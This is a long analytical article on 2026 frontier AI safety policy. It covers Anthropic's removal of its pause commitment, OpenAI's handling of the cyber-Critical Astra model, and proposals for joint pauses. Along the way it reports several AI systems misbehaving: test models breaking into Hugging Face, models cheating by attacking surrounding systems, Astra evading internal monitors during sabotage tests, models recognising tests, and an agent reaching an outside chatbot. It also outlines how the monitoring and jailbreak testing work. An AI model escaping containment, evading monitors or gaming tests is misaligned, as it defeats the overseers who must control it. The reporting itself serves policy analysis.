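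Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few details of who had promised what to whom.

Every version of the old promise had an escape clause and a procedure for amendment. But both forms of the clause applied only if a rival behaved recklessly, so a reader who knew them could still reasonably have expected Anthropic to pause in circumstances where it now promises nothing. The benefits had also come early, as they usually do with time-inconsistent promises. Employees had used the commitment to answer critics, and Thomas agrees that it played some role in recruitment. Schelling thought the best excuse for backing down was to reinterpret the original commitment. Some of Anthropic's defenders have done that, although Karnofsky mostly argues that the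 commitment was a mistake.

### How others judged the change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to retain a commitment it would not follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer was explaining in a structured way why it went ahead with its internal models.

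Their remaining worries were mostly about enforcement, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested promises it could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. Neither would have required Anthropic to pause while its rivals continued, so the argument about rivals doesn't explain why it left them out. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

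Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance rather than quietly breaking its word later. He wrote that almost nobody, including critics who wanted a pause, thought the company should pause purely because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said people should still hold the company accountable for making the promise.

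Mowshowitz mainly objected that the new policy contained only statements of intent. Karnofsky had been frustrated that people treated loosening the policy as dishonourable. Mowshowitz thought the prospect of that reaction had enforced the old commitments, and that Anthropic had made its future promises worth less by rejecting it. He said he would publicly admit his mistake if the company ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost.

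He also complained that Anthropic was now willing to cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else. That is partly right. The appendix still promises a delay if the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model, but it makes no such promise if the company is only slightly ahead or if the risk is biological weapons.

TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the change was a U-turn. He also said that if all its competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risks, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better. The appendix contains roughly that commitment, but it lapses if even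 one competitor is careless. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment causes alarm. Risk Reports may describe a growing danger more accurately than a threshold could, but each report might look only slightly worse than the one before, and the policy doesn't name a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

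### Three revisions in the spring

Anthropic had revised the new policy three times by the end of May. In version 3.1, dated 2 April, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. That had always been true, and it gives outsiders no assurance that the company will pause.

In the same update, Anthropic clarified that a model reaches the threshold for AI research only by doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. Readers had been unsure whether doubling researchers' productivity would be enough. The clarified threshold is harder to reach, because researchers can be twice as productive without progress becoming twice as fast. The change was more important than Anthropic's description of it as minor suggests, because the remaining promises to delay depend on the definition.

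Anthropic also announced that it had already met two of its Roadmap goals. It had launched its ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching the projects was an easy goal to meet, but the company replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

On 29 April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. The trust can now ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, and the company has to brief it regularly. This is probably the most useful of the revisions, because a review no longer depends entirely on Anthropic's view of its own models and redactions. Its usefulness depends on whether the trust is willing to challenge the company. Mowshowitz had little confidence in the trust, given its membership and the company's past conduct.

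In version 3.3, dated 26 May, Anthropic changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon "to better track the threat model of concern" and adjusted how it reports on the risks of individual models between its regular Risk Reports. Anthropic didn't say in its summary whether the new weapons threshold is higher or lower, though it published a marked-up copy of the changes. Karnofsky had said that revising the policy was slow and difficult, which was true of version 3.0, but the next three versions took three months in total.

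### "Not a safe AI company"

The dropped commitment came up again when Anthropic went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

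Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers cited the February rewrite and its removal of unilateral commitments to pause. They also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. The signatories included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, so signatories didn't necessarily want Anthropic to keep its promise to pause.

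The statement says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That is unfair to the February rewrite, which the company announced on its website and Karnofsky defended at length. It better describes the spring of 2025, when Anthropic dropped its promise about ASL-4 evaluations in what it called minor updates.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) explicitly linked the statement to the share sale, but there is little sign that investors minded. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the center's newsletter, reported that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week. It also reported that Anthropic had raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. It is unknown what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had kept its commitment, but dropping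 it evidently did not prevent a record sale.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models after all, so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

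## OpenAI's Astra model and the Critical threshold, August to September 2026

OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model almost four months before Anthropic announced its pause. Tests in August 2026 suggested that Astra, which was being prepared for release, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later confirmed that it had. As far as the public knows, no model had reached its developer's highest threshold before.

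Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development at that point until it has specified Critical safeguards. It had specified none when it wrote the rule in April 2025. The company released Astra 27 days after its first public warning.

### From warning to release

OpenAI was already under pressure to tighten its rules because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during testing in July. In response, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. A member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference in early August that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

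On the night of 6 August, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, and it published this conclusion the next day. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. The administration was then working out its own process for evaluating models before release, so OpenAI had good reason to keep it informed.

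On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account of what the company had stopped. It also announced that OpenAI would change the framework because the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that most of the framework's existing text dated from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

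On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it continued

OpenAI stopped some of its development work and continued the rest. Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does.

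| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run, apparently for a future version of Astra | Held it back until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Paused it from 7 August until it complied; a good deal was still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra training and tests that met the rules | Continued |
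| Smaller training runs | Continued under stricter controls, except for some experimental runs still on hold on 1 September |

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the rule took effect. If the rule applied as soon as Astra had the capability, OpenAI probably broke it, because some work on the model continued while the company was still defining the new security requirements. If the rule applied only once OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, the company never had to halt anything, because it had specified the safeguards by the time it made that decision on 1 September.

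The framework partly supports each interpretation. When a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI promises only to start work on safeguards before it makes a formal decision. But the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy settled this question by requiring the company to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show otherwise. OpenAI has no equivalent rule about halting, so it was unclear what "cannot rule out" obliged it to do.

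The Critical threshold also explains less of the slowdown than the headlines suggested. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Astra finding as its reasons for slowing down. But on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in, meant to give it time to strengthen its training systems.

The written threshold did have some direct effects once OpenAI made its finding about Astra. OpenAI already required monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. On 7 August it extended this to all of Astra's tool use, including ordinary work by employees. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to every other project involving cyberattack skills. OpenAI could introduce these measures quickly partly because the break-in had already forced it to start on the security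 work.

### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how much they cost. To monitor the model, small detectors check its internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

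The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power the models use to produce their output. OpenAI's figure does not cover the rest of its computing power, so Constantin overstated it in calling it "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". The monitoring is still a substantial recurring expense, and OpenAI has since taken on a similar one by monitoring Astra's tool use for customers after release.

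OpenAI had not announced a release date, so nobody outside the company knows how long the release was delayed, though a few weeks seems likely. It is also unclear how much of Astra's own training was left to halt in August. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes a post in which Sam Altman announced that training was complete and wrote that "caution is warranted". The closer a model is to completion, the less its developer loses by pausing training, although a delayed release still costs money.

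In the earlier worked example, a developer lost most when it kept its promise and its rival went ahead. OpenAI was in roughly that position, because in June Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. OpenAI's willingness to wait is therefore some evidence that it keeps its promises under competitive pressure. But OpenAI probably risked less than the example's loss of 10, which assumed that customers would leave, because few customers change suppliers over a few weeks.

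OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt users' legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity. The safeguards affect people who defend computer systems more, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that its limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

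### The evidence that Astra was Critical

A model at the Critical threshold can attack well-defended systems with little or no human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports automated tests, long trials on real software, and an assessment by Irregular, a security company. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
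| Working out how programs function without their source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking through software of the kind OpenAI uses to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test in which models turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to use the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still beat its predecessor by a wide margin on that test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody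 had reported.

The trials on real software come closest to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They could supervise for safety but not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

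This is impressive, but it doesn't quite match the threshold's definition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's trials covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it "observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets". Neither Astra nor its predecessor solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may use "hardened" more strictly than OpenAI, which would explain some of the difference.

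A company that wanted to avoid the top rating could have made a respectable case for High, and Schelling's remark about vague limits suggests that OpenAI had an interest in doing so. OpenAI rated Astra Critical anyway, which is probably the best evidence that it took its framework seriously. Still, the rating was much less of a burden on 1 September than it would have been on 7 August, because by then OpenAI was also ready to declare the safeguards sufficient. A Critical rating also has the benefit of showing customers how capable a model is.

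OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution, and below High in AI self-improvement. Neither finding required a halt.

### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks, and against Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The 2025 framework had already said that safeguards for Critical models would need to handle both dangers.

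To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that block dangerous answers, and investigated suspicious accounts. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cybersecurity prompts written to get around refusals, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account investigations matter because about one in twelve of these prompts still got past Astra's own training.

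OpenAI's automated attackers, which could read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing attacks, which OpenAI says it has dealt with. One part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked their attempts. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. That is reassuring, but OpenAI set the criteria, and it accepts that there are probably some jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request.

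The limits on access are easier to assess. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates that a flaw is real. The version available through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, completed 92 percent. Much of the protection against misuse therefore depends on how well OpenAI vets people and secures their accounts.

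OpenAI built a test, informed by the July break-in, to find out whether Astra might attack something unprompted. The test gave models extremely difficult cybersecurity tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public version, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks.

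On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card. It explained more about how the cheating test related to Astra's training, warned that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings, and pointed to signs that models can tell when they are being tested. Anyone who judged the release by the original version lacked some of these important qualifications.

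Monitoring is the weakest part of the case. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also warns that the monitor for customers' use, which runs alongside the model, may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after harm has occurred.

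OpenAI anticipated this problem in its framework, which requires the argument for the safeguards to hold up even if a model with High or Critical capabilities is able or inclined to undermine them. OpenAI's main answer is that Astra is less inclined to break rules than earlier models, and that training a model to behave well matters more than monitoring it. The test results support the first point, but they come partly from a model that may know when it is being tested. Monitoring was also supposed to provide protection if the training failed.

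### Who decided that this was enough

The examples of safeguards in the 2025 framework's appendix are all for models at High. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it never did, and its *Path to Astra* still links to the announcement of the 2025 version.

OpenAI therefore worked out its safeguards for Critical in the weeks after the July break-in, when Astra was already built or nearly built. It described them in general terms on 7 August, in more detail on 18 August, and most fully in September. These documents explain what OpenAI did for Astra, but none sets a general standard that the next Critical model would also have to meet, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

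The decision followed the framework's procedure. OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary that left out details useful to attackers. Irregular and the four companies that looked for jailbreaks supplied evidence but had no vote in the decision.

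During the same weeks, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team, which had done much of this work, had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated the report and then added OpenAI's response of 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, explaining that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

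Both accounts describe senior staff who each look after one kind of risk. The disagreement is mostly about whether those staff still form a team. Constantin worried that nobody now had the whole picture. OpenAI would presumably say that Jain does, though it had not previously named the executive in charge. There is no evidence that the reorganisation affected the decision on Astra. But a company that judges its own safeguards depends heavily on staff who are willing to object, so a reorganisation at that moment was bound to raise questions.

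### Did the rule work?

The Astra case is arguably a success for deciding early. OpenAI announced publicly that it could not rule out Critical capability within a day of reaching that conclusion. A company with no written threshold might have asked for another month of tests. OpenAI had defined the threshold and tied a halt to it 16 months earlier, so its managers could not easily treat the result as another good score.

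OpenAI also did more than many critics expected. Coggins and colleagues had concluded that its framework required no safety measures, and six months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity. In its August announcement, OpenAI compared its response to the one in June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology.

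The same dates also fit the view that OpenAI shaped the rule around the release. It declared Astra Critical only when it could also declare the safeguards sufficient, and it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. Because it had never defined a Critical standard, whatever safeguards it had built by the end of August could serve as one. Anthropic at least had to amend a published rule when it narrowed its protection against insiders, whereas OpenAI had no earlier standard to compare with the new one.

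One advantage of writing the safeguards late was that OpenAI knew by then what Astra could do and what had gone wrong in July. It could hardly have designed its test for cheating in April 2025, before the incident that inspired it. A detailed standard written then might also have missed the need to monitor models during training and testing, which turned out to be one of the most urgent problems. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out in July, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do.

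That doesn't excuse the lack of any standard. OpenAI could have decided in 2025 how often safeguards may fail, or who outside the company must agree that they are sufficient, without knowing which attacks to test for. Or it could have published its standard on 18 August and measured Astra against it two weeks later. Even that short interval would have let outsiders see whether OpenAI had set the standard before knowing that Astra met it.

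The threshold probably affected how quickly and openly OpenAI acted, but it did little to determine when the company could stop waiting. OpenAI was also fortunate that a few weeks of work produced safeguards it considered adequate. Karnofsky expected that securing a model against state-backed hackers might require a pause of years, and nothing in the Astra case suggests that OpenAI would accept one that long.

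The July break-in also exposed a limit of thresholds in general. The 2025 framework reserved its fullest protection during development for Critical models, but the main model involved in this serious incident was less capable than that. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, and was never meant for release.

### The rewrite and what replaced it for the time being

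As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework it announced more than three months earlier. The April 2025 text therefore still seems to apply, including its requirement to halt development at the Critical threshold. Outsiders cannot say whether the new version will keep that requirement, define a Critical standard or drop the clause on rivals.

In the meantime, OpenAI described its current practice in "Managing frontier AI risk", published on 18 November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the document divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each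 stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

The document covers development far more extensively than the 2025 framework did. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, monitors all their output during research, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of an order. These claims are more useful than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk because they are specific enough for a future incident to disprove. But they describe what OpenAI does today and are not commitments, so OpenAI can change them more easily, without anyone accusing it of breaking its word.

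An incident on 20 September had already let outsiders compare OpenAI's stated response times with its performance. Less than three weeks after Astra's release, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that should have prevented it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause work if they could not dismiss a top-level alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-level, staff took much longer than they should have. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two further barriers.

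OpenAI has more time to prepare for the next Critical threshold, at least in biology. It reported in September that Astra had scored below the Critical line on all four of its new tests of biological design. The company had also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts and used their advice to extend its list of possible safeguards. It was also developing four detailed scenarios of how someone might misuse a Critical model. If OpenAI publishes a standard based on this work before a model reaches the threshold, outsiders will be able to check the model's safeguards against it, which they could not do with Astra.

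## The pauses of 2026 and proposals for joint limits

OpenAI had a written threshold to act on when it paused some of its work on Astra in August, but Anthropic slowed down that autumn without one. Anthropic's chief executive announced three measures, which he described as voluntary, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.) It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

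### Restraint at the company's discretion

Anthropic delayed training its next model because it decided the model needed better security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developer intends) than the company could then provide. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

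So a developer can accept a real setback even when no rule requires it. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the delay. The company had said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it would have broken no promise by starting the training run on time. Anthropic also gave no measure of the higher standard in the paragraph announcing the delay, so when training starts, outsiders will have little basis for judging whether the standard has been met.

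They can't easily check the delay either. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a deception that blatant. A whistleblower probably would expose an outright lie, but would be less likely to expose a delay that happened to suit the company's schedule.

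Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's restraint. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals that matched it would still not be safe.

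### What the delays would buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The model produces a wide range of possible dates, and the published figures are medians. The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic has postponed a training run but not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run should produce a better AI model when it starts.

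The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, on all frontier developers. Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
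| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Lifland's figures assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. He also assumes that developers keep waiting throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

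These numbers come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so their exact values deserve little weight. Comparing the measures is more useful. The training delay received most of the attention, but the 14-day wait would gain several times as much time if Anthropic kept to it.

Amodei and his critics were measuring different things, since six weeks could be a large part of Anthropic's lead over a rival and still barely change when somebody builds a dangerous model. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept a competitive disadvantage than that the delay reduced risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days,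 he decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

Most of the year's proposals aimed to slow all the leading developers at once. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In July, employees of the leading developers signed a petition for the tools to pace AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* names Amodei, three of his co-founders and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, among the signatories. Because the petition was for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, people who disagreed about when to slow down could all sign it.

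By September, Amodei wanted to use it, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

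He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.
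2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, particularly China.

According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips they all use, had publicly opposed slowing down.

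The November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The waiting period would limit the speed of self-improvement. The fifth principle is pacing. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei discusses blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

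That is close to the conditional commitment Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every developer and the government would enforce it. This is consistent with the company's argument at the time, which was against stopping alone. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and he and his colleagues argue that safety cases are currently the wrong basis for pacing. He does support letting the government block dangerous models. He expects its decisions to be contentious, but prefers them to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

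### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the Seoul commitments, are not among these companies.

Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

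- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord's provision on outside auditors is firmer than the one in the Seoul commitments, which left companies to use outside evaluators "as appropriate". But the Accord sets no capability threshold, and none of its four layers commits a company to holding back a model. That may explain why Huang could sign it less than three weeks after opposing a slowdown. At the White House, he said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

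The Accord has no legal force, although its signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government can do much more than this; according to Parekh, it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June.

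The agreement became easier to check in December, when the White House published deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every published deadline before an outsider had examined anything.

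### One failed test, several pauses

A much stricter scheme had been available since September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a GovAI paper, proposed that one model's test results should stop work at several companies:

1. Developers, or outsiders, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already released, and publishes no related research.
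3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer secures the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

The other developers could learn of the failure from the company itself, from a public announcement, or from an auditor that tests models for all of them. The paper outlines four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, each sign a contract with the same auditor, or pause because the law requires it.

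Coordinated pausing removes much of the reason to break a promise. In the earlier worked example, a developer that broke its promise lost 5, with 3 from the penalty and 2 from its share of the expected harm. A developer that waited lost 10 if its rival went ahead but only 4 if the rival waited too, so it would keep its promise only if it expected the rival to wait. Under the scheme, a failed test is supposed to make the rival wait automatically.

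It would also be very intrusive. If it had applied in August 2026, OpenAI's finding about Astra could have obliged Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Anthropic might well have replied that the models were not similar enough. Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of "similar" to later research, and they don't settle how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause. They want the threshold to be very high because pausing is disruptive, but low enough to catch dangerous models.

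In a 2023 survey of experts that the paper cites, 93 percent of the 51 respondents agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They were not promising to stop their own company's work because of a competitor's test result, which is much harder than agreeing with the general idea.

### Competition law

An agreement to pause might be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

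The legal risk depends on which version of the GovAI scheme companies choose. If each company pauses on its own, there is no agreement to challenge, but no company can be sure the others will follow. A formal pact carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's product. The provisions that would make a pause work, such as a duty to notify rivals and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

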